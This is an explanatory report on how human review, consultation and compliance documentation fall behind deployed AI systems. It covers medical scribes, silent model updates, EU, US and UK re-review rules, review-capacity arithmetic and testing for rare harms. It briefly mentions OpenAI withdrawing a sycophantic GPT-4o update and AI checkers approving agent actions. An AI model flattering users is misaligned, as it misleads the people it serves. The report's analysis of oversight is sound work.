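# Gaps in human review and documentation for deployed AI systems

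## What review, consultation and documentation cover, and how deployed systems change

Hospitals, benefits offices, banks and employers now run software that uses AI models to draft text, score cases or recommend decisions. A deployed system is such a model in real use, together with its instructions, its data, the tools it can use, its users and the work around it. Organisations safeguard these systems mainly by having people approve them and check their outputs, consulting those affected, and keeping compliance documentation, the records meant to show that a system meets rules or policy. Most of this work describes the system as it stood on one date, but the system keeps changing afterwards, sometimes without the organisation's knowledge.

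One example of a deployed AI system is an ambient scribe, which listens to a medical consultation, transcribes it, and uses a large language model to draft the clinical note, a referral letter or a set of clinical codes. Suppose a hospital in England buys one from a software company, which rents its model from a developer such as OpenAI. NHS England, which leads the health service there, sets out what the hospital should do in *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, dates the current third version of the guidance to 29 July 2026.

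### From purchase to routine use

In launch review, people decide whether a system or an update may be released. At the hospital, this starts before anyone signs a contract. The hospital appoints a Clinical Safety Officer, who lists what could go wrong, such as an allergy left out of a note, a hypothetical remark that the scribe records as a diagnosis, or a note that arrives too late. The supplier provides a safety case, and the hospital writes a second one for its own wards. Information governance staff help to complete a data protection impact assessment. An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system may harm, how, and what is done about it. Someone also has to establish whether the product counts as a medical device. A pilot may run for up to four months, and NHS England warns hospitals not to use one to bypass the other steps.

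*Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), a study in which researchers worked with lawyers on medical AI tools, recommends that the hospital go further. Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask for error measures that correspond to concrete harms. It should also make the supplier's continued reporting of those measures a condition of the contract.

Much of the file comes from the supplier. The national registry of scribe suppliers is self-certified. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, officials make only preliminary checks that a supplier's entry is complete, and the supplier is responsible for keeping it current. The main documents, and the kind of change that would leave each one out of date, are these:

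| Document | Who writes it | What it records | What would outdate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Model developer | Intended uses and test results of one model | Replacement of the model |
| Supplier's safety case | Scribe company | Evidence that the product is safe | A new model, new instructions, a new speech component |
| Registry entry | Scribe company | Functions, integration, compliance evidence | Any product change the company does not report |
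| Hospital's safety case and hazard log | Hospital, under its Clinical Safety Officer | Ways the tool could harm patients in this setting, and precautions | A new ward, a new function, a change in how staff check notes |
| Data protection impact assessment | Hospital, with information governance staff | What personal data the tool handles, why, and on what legal basis | A new data source, longer retention, a new subcontractor |
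| Approved note | Clinician | That a clinician accepted this text | Nothing, since it concerns a single output |

Once the scribe is live, review shifts to output review, in which a person checks a single AI output or proposed action before it takes effect. The clinician reads, corrects and approves the draft before it enters the patient's record. NHS England's information governance guidance, *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, states that staff are professionally responsible for what a scribe collects on their behalf.

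Hospitals usually keep only the approved note after this check. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that hospitals should normally delete the audio and transcript once a clinician has verified the summary, unless they can justify keeping them, for instance to monitor the tool. This protects patients' privacy, but unless a hospital has already justified keeping the records, it cannot later compare a note with what the patient said.

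Stakeholder consultation, which means asking the people a system affects, or their representatives, for their views on it, differs for staff and patients. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a hospital that set up its own language model. The hospital needed the agreement of its board, its data protection and security officers, its compliance department and its works council, the elected body that represents employees. The works council agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and that the hospital collected no usage statistics to monitor employees. For patients, NHS England asks a hospital to explain what the scribe records and who will use the result, and to give people the chance to object. The hospital should also confirm that the tool copes with different accents, and watch whether any group hesitates to seek care because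 of it. A patient can therefore refuse the scribe at her own appointment, but these steps alone give her no say in which tool the hospital buys or how many errors it will tolerate.

After launch, the hospital is supposed to audit notes, read incident reports and collect its own performance data, separately from the manufacturer's. It should also have a process for reviewing changes in functionality, to see whether they alter the product's regulatory status. Such a change is a re-review trigger, an event or date that obliges an organisation to examine an approved system again. Laws add other triggers. A trigger based on functionality works when the scribe gains a button for suggesting treatment, but it may not work when the underlying model is replaced and the list of functions stays the same.

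### How the tool changes after approval

The model is almost certain to be replaced within two years. Microsoft, which rents out OpenAI's models among others, sets the retirement date of a generally available model 18 months after its launch and does not grant extensions. Its guidance on model versions describes three settings customers can choose from: move to each new default version as it appears, move when the current version expires, or never move automatically, in which case the tool stops working on the day of retirement. Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 and automatically upgraded standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1, a model from a later generation. A hospital that had approved a scribe on one of those versions in September 2025 would have been using another model six months later. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so under the 18-month rule Microsoft would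 retire it around May 2027, less than two years after the hospital approved the scribe.

OpenAI has similar notice periods for customers who rent its models directly. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Several of its speech transcription models, the sort of component a scribe needs, are listed for shutdown on 26 February 2027.

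Who receives the notice matters as much as how early it arrives. Microsoft notifies subscription owners at least 60 days before retirement, and OpenAI notifies customers who are actively using the model. In this example, the scribe company gets the notice in both cases, and the hospital hears about the change only if the scribe company passes it on. Otherwise, even an announced change is a silent update for the hospital, meaning a change to a model or its settings that the organisations or people using it are not told about. Hospitals that run an open-weights model (one whose files anyone may download) on their own machines are better placed, because the model changes only when they change it.

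A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 25 September 2026 the company fixed a fault that had degraded image understanding in two models released three days earlier, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The log also records that OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" at a new model in August, October and November 2026, though it recommends other models for production use.

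*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how much such a replacement can matter. It reports tests of seven versions of a scribe called Hyperscribe on 823 cases, with drafts scored against criteria that clinicians had written for each case. Three rounds of work on instructions and structure left the median score where it began, between 83% and 84%. When the team moved to newer models, the median rose to about 95% and the lower quartile rose from 58.5% to 81%. The largest change in the product's behaviour thus came from a component that the supplier does not make and that a hospital would have had no part in choosing. The change was an improvement, though several of the researchers work for the supplier. A higher median could still hide worse notes for some specialty or group of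 patients, which a hospital would discover only by testing its own cases. Testing each version costs about $3,600 in computing once the test apparatus exists, but building the apparatus took twenty clinicians 919 hours, and it belongs to the supplier.

New instructions and settings are harder to track because both suppliers and users can change them. In live use of Hyperscribe, one clinician complained that a draft note had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The team rewrote the instruction on recognising speakers and switched to another speech-to-text provider. Shah and colleagues also let users write custom instructions about how a note should look. NHS England warns that such free-text instructions can take a scribe beyond its intended purpose, for example into suggesting diagnoses, even if the user does not intend this. A hospital can inspect its own templates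 if it keeps them, but it normally cannot read the supplier's instructions.

The patients change too. A hospital that extends the scribe from a general clinic to a stroke unit knows it has done so and can check whether the tool handles impaired speech. A gradual change in who attends the clinic, or in how they speak, doesn't prompt the same check. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, and it can degrade performance. The hospital can detect drift only by measuring errors repeatedly and breaking them down by group.

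New connected tools let a drafting aid take actions. A scribe that begins by producing text may later book appointments or write codes into the record. The hospital will usually notice a connection to its own record system, because its IT staff have to grant access, but it is less likely to notice connections on the supplier's side. Since 30 October 2026, developers who use OpenAI's service for building agents (systems that carry out tasks through tools) have been able to replace the whole list of tools during a session. A setting introduced on the same day has a model, instead of a person, approve or refuse some of the agent's requests, so a supplier could remove a human check by changing one field.

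Staff may also find new uses for a tool that nobody has altered. If managers start to rank clinicians by the completeness of their scribe notes, or a clinic uses the summaries to decide whom to call back first, errors will have different consequences. Reliance on the tool can also grow without anyone noticing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, and habituation is a reviewer's loss of scrutiny through repeated exposure to mostly acceptable cases. A clinician who corrected every fifth draft in the first month may correct every fiftieth in the second year, because the drafts improved or because she stopped reading closely. The hospital would need records of edits and reading time to tell which, or seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases to measure how often reviewers catch them. A condition like the one the works council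 imposed is reasonable for employees, but it would prevent the hospital from collecting much of that evidence.

### Controls on paper and in use

Near the end of its second year, the hospital may therefore hold a complete file on a scribe whose model, instructions and role in the clinic have since changed. *Board Oversight of AI*, written by Erpenbach for company boards, explains how this happens by distinguishing procedural from operational continuity. Procedural continuity means that a system keeps its approval, its documents and its place on the risk register. Operational continuity means that it still does the job that reviewers examined. A system can keep the first and lose the second without anyone breaking a rule. For example, a provider's routine update need not trigger a new review, because the formal process still refers to the original authorisation.

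Erpenbach proposes a periodic "functional continuity review" to check whether the system still shapes the same decision, with the same risk, as the one people approved. She would have boards treat material model updates, changes of provider and new integrations as events that may reopen approval. Her cases are hypothetical, so they show that a system's role can diverge from what was approved, but not how often this happens. The proposal also depends heavily on which changes count as material. Reopening the safety case at every alteration would be impractical for a hospital. If it left that judgment to its supplier, though, it could again be relying on an approval that no longer fits the system.

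In *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, the lawyers Loring and Baptista (2026) distinguish between a control as stated, as operated and as evidenced. This distinction applies even if the scribe never changes. The stated control is the hospital's policy that clinicians review every note. The operating control is whatever makes review happen: time between appointments, a transcript to compare with the draft, and the freedom to reject the draft without falling behind. The evidence is the record that review took place and what it involved. A log of approvals proves that someone pressed a button, but it is little evidence that she compared the draft with anything.

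Loring and Baptista propose testing a control by examining eight elements: its trigger, the actor, the information available, the actor's authority, the timing, the evidence, the response to a problem, and whether failures change later practice. For the scribe, the weak points are probably the information available once the transcript is gone and the trigger if nobody tells the hospital about a new model.

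Oversight and control also differ, though policies often use the words interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) define control as operational measures, taken before or during use, that prevent failures. They define oversight as review after the event, or a policy and governance function, that detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid them. A clinician who can stop a wrong note before it reaches the record exercises control. The quarterly audit of old notes is oversight, and it prevents failures only if somebody acts on the findings. The hospital may have some oversight of the supplier's model, through its contract and its own monitoring, but almost no control over it.

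Both depend on the ability to detect failures, which can be lost when the use changes. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger can take over. The plan fails once the car carries children, even though the car itself hasn't changed. They conclude that operators must reassess oversight whenever use changes, and they propose that the documentation for each method state the conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it.

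This is why the statement that "a human is in the loop" establishes so little. Loring and Baptista point out that the phrase covers a person who examines the underlying evidence independently, one who reads only the machine's recommendation, one who sees only the cases the system flags, and one who merely appears in the workflow. AB magazine's *AI buck stops with boards*, published for accountants, suggests that directors ask how many AI decisions receive human review each day and what happens when there are too many for the reviewers to handle. The hospital could truthfully answer "a clinician approves every note" throughout both years, even though the model changed twice and the clinicians read less and less. The evidence has to show whether reviewers, using the records they have, catch the harms of the system as it runs now, and whether the organisation would find out if they stopped.

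## What rules require when an approved system changes

The legal triggers for reviewing a system again take three forms. Calendar triggers require a review on a set date or at a set interval, such as a yearly risk assessment. Event triggers apply when a specific event occurs, whatever its size, such as the first use of a system or a serious incident. Threshold triggers apply when someone judges a change large enough to matter, which laws describe with words like "substantial", "significant" or "material". Most of the rules below rely on thresholds, and the company responsible for the system usually decides whether a change meets them.

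| Rule | Who must look again | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that sell or use them | Threshold: substantial modification. Event: first use, for some users | In force, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| US medical device rules | Device manufacturers | Threshold: a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Apply now |
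| UK Online Safety Act | Search services and services that carry users' content | Threshold: before a significant change | Applies now |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Calendar: every year. Threshold: before functions with a likely critical impact | Applies now |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Event: a new model. Threshold: a substantially modified one | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
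| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Developers that signed it | Threshold: the safety justification no longer holds. Calendar: every six months for top models | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, lists the Act as in force, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators' reasons were that technical standards and national authorities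 were not ready.

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including software versions, human oversight arrangements, and changes the provider makes over the system's life. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The European Union's Omnibus provides for outside assessment bodies for only one of the Annex III uses, biometric systems, so a company that sells a hiring tool assesses its own tool.

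A provider must update the documentation after any change, but Article 43 requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition is partly circular in practice, because a provider has to know whether a change affects compliance before it can tell whether it must check compliance. A provider that tests little will therefore find few substantial modifications.

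Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, but mentions this exemption only for systems that continue to learn after release. Article 3's definition of a substantial modification excludes any change foreseen in the original assessment, whether or not the system continues to learn. On that reading, the seller of a hiring tool could include a future replacement of the underlying model in its first assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed such a plan must be.

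*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a change that could fall below the threshold. A chatbot that advises on creditworthiness searches a document library before it answers. Three weeks after the assessment, the company rebuilds the library's index, and the rate of invented statements rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody reassesses the chatbot, because the model is the same. Paul and Nandy argue that new prompts, rebuilt indexes and small amounts of additional training all alter a system's behaviour without clearly meeting the definition. However, the definition does not depend on whether the model changed, and an error rate that more than doubles could well affect compliance with the Act's accuracy requirement. The example is therefore better evidence that a provider could overlook such a change than that the law would allow it.

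Other duties continue while the system is in use, but none sets a date for another review. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits and notice malfunctions. It mentions automation bias, but nothing in it triggers a later check of whether oversight still works. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a plan the provider writes. The European Union's Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for these plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring duties begin.

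Article 27 deals most directly with the people affected. Before first using a system, certain deployers must write a fundamental rights impact assessment covering how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and who will oversee it. They must update the assessment if they consider that any of this has changed. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and some insurance systems, so most private employers are exempt. Under the Omnibus, deployers may refer to sections of an existing data protection impact assessment instead of writing them again, but if those sections are outdated, the rights assessment may be wrong too.

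Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a provider first sold a high-risk system of a given type and model before the relevant start date, the amended Article 111 applies the Act to that type and model only after "significant changes" in its design. A vendor that makes its first sale in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without complying, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Union explains this rule in terms of individual units. That suits a machine with a model number, but hosted software has no units, and its vendor may alter it every week. The exemption also gives the vendor a reason to describe each alteration as minor.

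### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed method of approving changes in advance. A manufacturer ordinarily needs new authorisation for a major change in a device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress added an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what manufacturers of AI devices should include in a plan, and the 2025 edition keeps the same structure.

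A manufacturer of software that flags suspicious skin lesions might expect to retrain its model on images from new cameras. Its plan would describe that modification and the performance it should achieve. A protocol would specify how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set beforehand, and release it. An impact assessment would weigh the benefits and risks. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. If it fails, or the manufacturer departs from the protocol, release will probably require a new application. The FDA warns that a deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

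The FDA recommends that the label state that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance, and explain how the manufacturer will tell users about them. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a plan, a competitor relying on it must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes later made under the plan. This stops one company's unreviewed changes from becoming the baseline for the next company's product.

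Uptake has been low. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* cites an early count by Brendan O'Leary, a former FDA official, of roughly three dozen authorisations that included a plan. A later research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using plans, and called this a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

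Several explanations are consistent with such counts. Manufacturers may rarely alter their models, or may find it hard to specify future changes and pass marks years ahead. They may also judge most of their changes too small to need authorisation, with or without a plan. That last explanation would be the most worrying, because for most devices the manufacturer records a change below the threshold in its own files without submitting it to the FDA.

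### Platforms and frontier models

Unlike the AI Act's monitoring duties, the two laws on online services require an assessment before a change is made. The UK Online Safety Act requires a service to assess the risk of illegal content, and to do so again before making any significant change to its design or operation. The service must also keep the assessment up to date, and Ofcom, the regulator, advises reviewing it at least every twelve months. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks every year, and also before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The proceedings over Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, concern duties of this kind.

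Under the EU's Omnibus, when the AI Office examines an AI system built into one of these platforms, it starts from the platform's own risk assessments and audits. This avoids duplicate work, but if a platform decides not to treat a new AI function as critical, the AI Office could have little to start from.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must include how the developer decides when a modification is substantial enough to report. These larger developers therefore set their own thresholds, which outsiders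 can read and object to.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the broadest set of triggers. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, such as help with building biological weapons. Signatories send the AI Office a model report that explains why they consider those risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe the explanation no longer holds, for instance after further training, access to new tools, a material change in how people use the model, or a serious incident. If the cause is a deliberate change, they must finish the update before releasing the changed model. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed.

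Events outside the developer's control therefore count under the code, which is unusual among these rules. But signing the code is voluntary, and the European Union describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. The reports also concern large-scale dangers, so a model could become worse at summarising job applications while everything in its model report remained true.

### One hiring tool, three changes

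Suppose a private company in the EU buys a tool that summarises job applications for its recruiters, and the tool's vendor rents the language model from a developer. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of arrangement with an Italian bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The EU AI Act lists tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The vendor is responsible for compliance but depends on the developer for much of the technical information needed to prove it.

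The developer then alters the hosted model without renaming it or telling the vendor, and the summaries begin to leave out part-time work. The employer starts recruiting abroad, so applications arrive with unfamiliar qualifications and career paths. Recruiters who used to read the summaries start using the tool to rank applicants.

The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply and that the tool is not exempt as an older product. The rules for medical devices and online services do not normally cover hiring tools, so their rows show how the same triggers would work if they did.

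| Trigger | Silent model update | New applicant population | Summarising becomes ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: substantial modification | Only if the vendor finds out and judges that compliance is affected | No, because the tool is the same | Yes, if the vendor adds the function |
| AI Act: update to impact assessment | Unlikely | Public employers only | Public employers only |
| AI Act: post-market monitoring | If the vendor measures the quality of summaries | If it breaks errors down by group | If it can see how customers use the tool |
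| FDA-style authorisation | Yes, if significant and the vendor finds out | If the vendor extends the intended use | Yes, as a major change in intended use |
| Online Safety Act-style assessment | No, if the vendor did not make the change | Unlikely | Yes, if significant |
| Digital Services Act-style assessment | At the yearly review | At the yearly review | Before release, if critical |
| SB 53 report | If the developer considers the change substantial | No | No |
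| Code of practice report | If it undermines the case on systemic risk | No | Unlikely |

A silent update does not activate most of these triggers because the company with the duty does not know that anything has changed. The vendor's technical documentation becomes wrong, and the vendor has no reason to correct it. Article 53 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires model developers to keep their documentation current and make it available to companies that build on their models, but a vendor could still miss an updated document that nobody pointed out.

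A contract could close much of this gap. The amended Article 25 requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the vendor needs to comply, and breaches are subject to fines. The article does not expressly mention notice of changes, though a vendor could reasonably insist on it. US device rules are clearer on this point. Since February 2026 they have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality standard under which manufacturers, where applicable, have suppliers agree in writing to tell them about relevant changes beforehand. Without such notice, the vendor would have to compare summaries with applications to discover the missing part-time work, and Article 72 does not specify how often to do that.

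The rules have a different weakness when the applicant population changes but the tool does not. Article 26 always requires the employer to follow the vendor's instructions and, where it controls the input data, to ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. But no particular event obliges the employer to check. If a public hospital started recruiting nurses abroad, it would have to update its impact assessment once it considered the affected groups to have changed. A private clinic that did the same would normally have no such assessment to update.

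Both would also be subject to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which requires organisations to review a data protection impact assessment when the risk changes. That duty already applies, but it works only if the employer realises that a change in applicants may change the system's errors. If the mix of applicants shifts over three years, the employer has no obvious point at which to check. The EU's Omnibus has made testing easier by allowing employers, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias, though it expressly states that they are not obliged to do so.

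The rules work best for the move to ranking, provided the vendor makes the change. If the tool was already high-risk, a ranking function alters its intended purpose and requires a new conformity assessment. The vendor might instead have claimed at the start that summarising was a preparatory task, which Article 6 can exempt from the high-risk rules. It would have had to document that claim before selling the tool, and a ranking function would end the exemption. (The exemption never covers profiling of people, so it may not have been available even for summaries.)

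Recruiters can also produce a ranking without a new function by telling the tool to put the candidates in order. If this turns an exempt tool into a high-risk one, Article 25 can make the employer its provider, with a duty to document a system it did not build. The original vendor must normally help by supplying documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. But under the amended article, the vendor does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system, and a cautious vendor will put this condition in its contract. A recruiter who calls the applicants with the most favorable summaries first also gives the tool a new role, without typing an instruction or setting off any of the triggers in the table.

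In December 2026, the employer's position is weaker than the table suggests because the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. Of the triggers described here, the privacy review is the main one left. The tool could stay outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027 if the vendor first sold it before then. Recruiting abroad or improvising a ranking would not change that, because neither alters the tool's design. A silent update might, but only if someone detected it and called it significant.

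### The case for thresholds

Regulators have good reason not to require approval of every change, because repairs would have to wait too. The FDA presents change control plans as a way to let manufacturers keep improving a device without a new application each time. It aims to decide an ordinary application within 90 days of review. OpenAI fixed the fault in its models' image understanding three days after releasing them. If every change had needed approval, customers who had already adopted those models might have kept the fault for months. A rule that delayed new models would also have left patients with worse notes from Shah and colleagues' medical scribe.

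The image fault also supports the opposite case, because it reached customers through a new release. Without testing a release, neither the developer nor its customers can reliably tell whether it repairs a fault or introduces one. The concern about delay applies to prior approval, not to requirements that a supplier tell customers about a change and rerun its tests. Those steps can be fairly cheap once a supplier has built its tests. The FDA's standard fee for an ordinary application exceeds $20,000, more than five times what Shah and colleagues paid to test each new version.

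Paul and Nandy propose a graduated framework of this kind. Their software monitors an AI system for shifts in its outputs and for changes to its documents, prompts and additional training. Lesser signals start automated tests within four hours, more serious ones add a manual review within 48 hours, and only signs of a new capability lead to a full reassessment. Because the software monitors outputs, it could in principle flag an unannounced update. Paul and Nandy report that in two company deployments their framework reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit with about 75% less labour. This was a small trial by the framework's designers, and it cannot show whether the software would catch harms that the auditors missed. The software could also miss errors that affect a small group of applicants, because these may barely change the overall pattern of outputs.

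The main argument for adding a fixed review date as a backstop is that it does not depend on somebody choosing the right signals, as graduated tests still do. A yearly review could catch all three changes to the hiring tool even if nobody had noticed them. However, it would come six months after a change on average, and it would help only if the reviewers tested the tool on current applications instead of rereading its file.

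## The arithmetic of review capacity, rare harms and outdated records

Yearly reviews and daily output checks can find only what reviewers have the time and data to find. Four short calculations show how quickly reviewers run out of both. Most of the inputs are invented round numbers, so the results illustrate how each limit works and do not estimate any real organisation's performance.

### Review capacity

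Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that drafts 720 letters a day, and one employee has six hours a day to check them. That leaves 30 seconds per letter. If a proper check against the claimant's file takes five minutes, she can check 72 letters, or 10%. Checking them all would take ten people. This assumes that every letter takes equally long and that she works as well in the sixth hour as in the first.

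Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the general condition as V × L ≤ C: the number of outputs, multiplied by the time each one needs, must not exceed the reviewing time available. An office over this limit can skim the letters, skip some, or let them wait. *AI Space Physics* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI institutions, gives the rule for a backlog:

tomorrow's backlog = today's backlog + arrivals − capacity (but never less than zero)

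If the office held every letter until someone had checked it, the backlog would grow by 648 letters a day. After 20 working days it would reach 12,960 letters, or 180 days' work. A small excess would also create a backlog, but more slowly. With 80 letters a day and capacity to check 72, about 2,000 letters would be waiting after 250 working days, and a new one would wait 28 working days to be checked.

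Queues also form below capacity, because work arrives irregularly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for tasks that arrive at random times:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average time per task

Here ρ is the share of the team's time the work takes, and v measures how much the tasks vary in length (the variance of their lengths divided by the square of the mean length). If every check takes exactly five minutes, v is zero, and a letter waits ten minutes on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and almost 48 minutes when she is busy 95% of the time.

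Variation in task length matters because AI can make most tasks shorter but a few much longer. Suppose a team receives three tasks an hour and completes each by hand in ten minutes. It then adopts an AI system that drafts the answers, and checking each draft takes four minutes. One draft in fifty contains an error that the check misses and that later takes the team 200 minutes to repair. The average time per task falls from ten minutes to eight, but the average wait rises from five minutes to 35. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between faster tasks and slower work the "variance wedge". Their result comes from a mathematical model that assumes the same people check the drafts and do the repairs.

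Risk-based sampling makes better use of limited capacity. If 2% of the 720 letters contain a serious error, about 14 faulty letters arrive each day, and a random sample of 72 would include one or two of them. If a scoring tool placed half the faulty letters in the riskiest tenth, a reviewer who read that tenth would see seven. But nobody would read the other 648 letters, so any kind of error that the tool doesn't detect would go out every time. The office could use 12 of its 72 checks for random letters from the low-risk group, but it would then miss about one more error of a known type each day.

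A growing queue can also raise the threshold for checking a draft. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the efficient response is to check only riskier drafts and to spend less time even on those. A manager who watches waiting times would see an improvement. Fixing the threshold in advance would stop reviewers from skipping more drafts as the queue grows, but claimants would then wait longer in busy weeks.

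Another option is to have a second AI system read every letter. Naito objects that a fallible checker also needs checking, and that a person who approves its results without checking them certifies something nobody has reviewed. This is a good argument against trusting an untested checker, but it is less convincing against automated checks in general, because testing a sample of the checker's decisions takes far less time than reading every letter. The sample must include letters the checker passed, since a checker built on a similar model to the drafting system may miss the same mistakes.

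Hiring helps only for a while if the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage. Naito calculates that at 30% growth a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. He therefore proposes capping the amount of work admitted for review, measured by countable features such as the number of pages. In his simulation, the cap gained a median of three years over better supervision alone, although he assumed the inputs rather than measuring them. A cap also makes people wait, including, in a benefits office, some who need the money for rent.

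Naito limits this argument to fields where anyone can submit work. He cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's total. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital's medical scribe is different because the number of notes depends on the number of appointments, so too little time for each note is a more likely problem than endless growth in the number of notes.

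### Rare harms

A small test can miss a rare harm. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 50,000, and its developer tests 10,000 conversations of the kind that users will have. The chance that none of them contains dangerous advice is (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 82%, so the test has about an 18% chance of including at least one case.

If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the dangerous advice would reach 10,000 people a week. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published after withdrawing an update to that model.

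A test that finds no bad cases still puts an upper limit on how often they are likely to occur. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no complications of the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n. At that rate, a clean test would happen only 5% of the time. For a small rate p, the chance of a clean test is about e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3.

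After 10,000 clean conversations, the developer can rule out rates of harm above roughly 1 in 3,300. At that rate, 500 million weekly conversations would still include 150,000 harmful ones. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 50,000 would take 150,000 clean conversations, and the developer would have to start the count again whenever a new model replaced the one tested. Shah and colleagues' 823 test cases for their medical scribe are ample for comparing the typical quality of two versions, but an error that never appeared in them could still affect one note in 274.

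The rule also assumes graders recognise the harm when they see it. If they notice only half the cases, the chance of catching the 1-in-50,000 harm falls from 18% to under 10%, and the bound doubles to 6/n.

The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is pessimistic and misleads people who use it to compare or combine risks. For example, a hospital might compare two scribes, one with 100 clean tests and the other with 1,000. The limits would be 3% and 0.3%, but only because the second scribe was tested more, and the first may be safer.

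Developers can learn more from a small test by estimating the probability that each question produces a harmful answer, even if the answer it received was harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) finds that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. Its method fits a line through the ten highest values in a test and extends it to the scale of real use. When the method used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

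A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a release decision, though it is better than no forecast. Jones and colleagues also assume that test questions resemble those in real use, and their method requires the developer to name the harmful behaviour beforehand.

OpenAI has started to address the first of these problems by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, and that for GPT-5.4 it finalised its forecasts before looking at data from real use. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, predicting whether a problem will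 grow is easier than predicting how many people it will affect.

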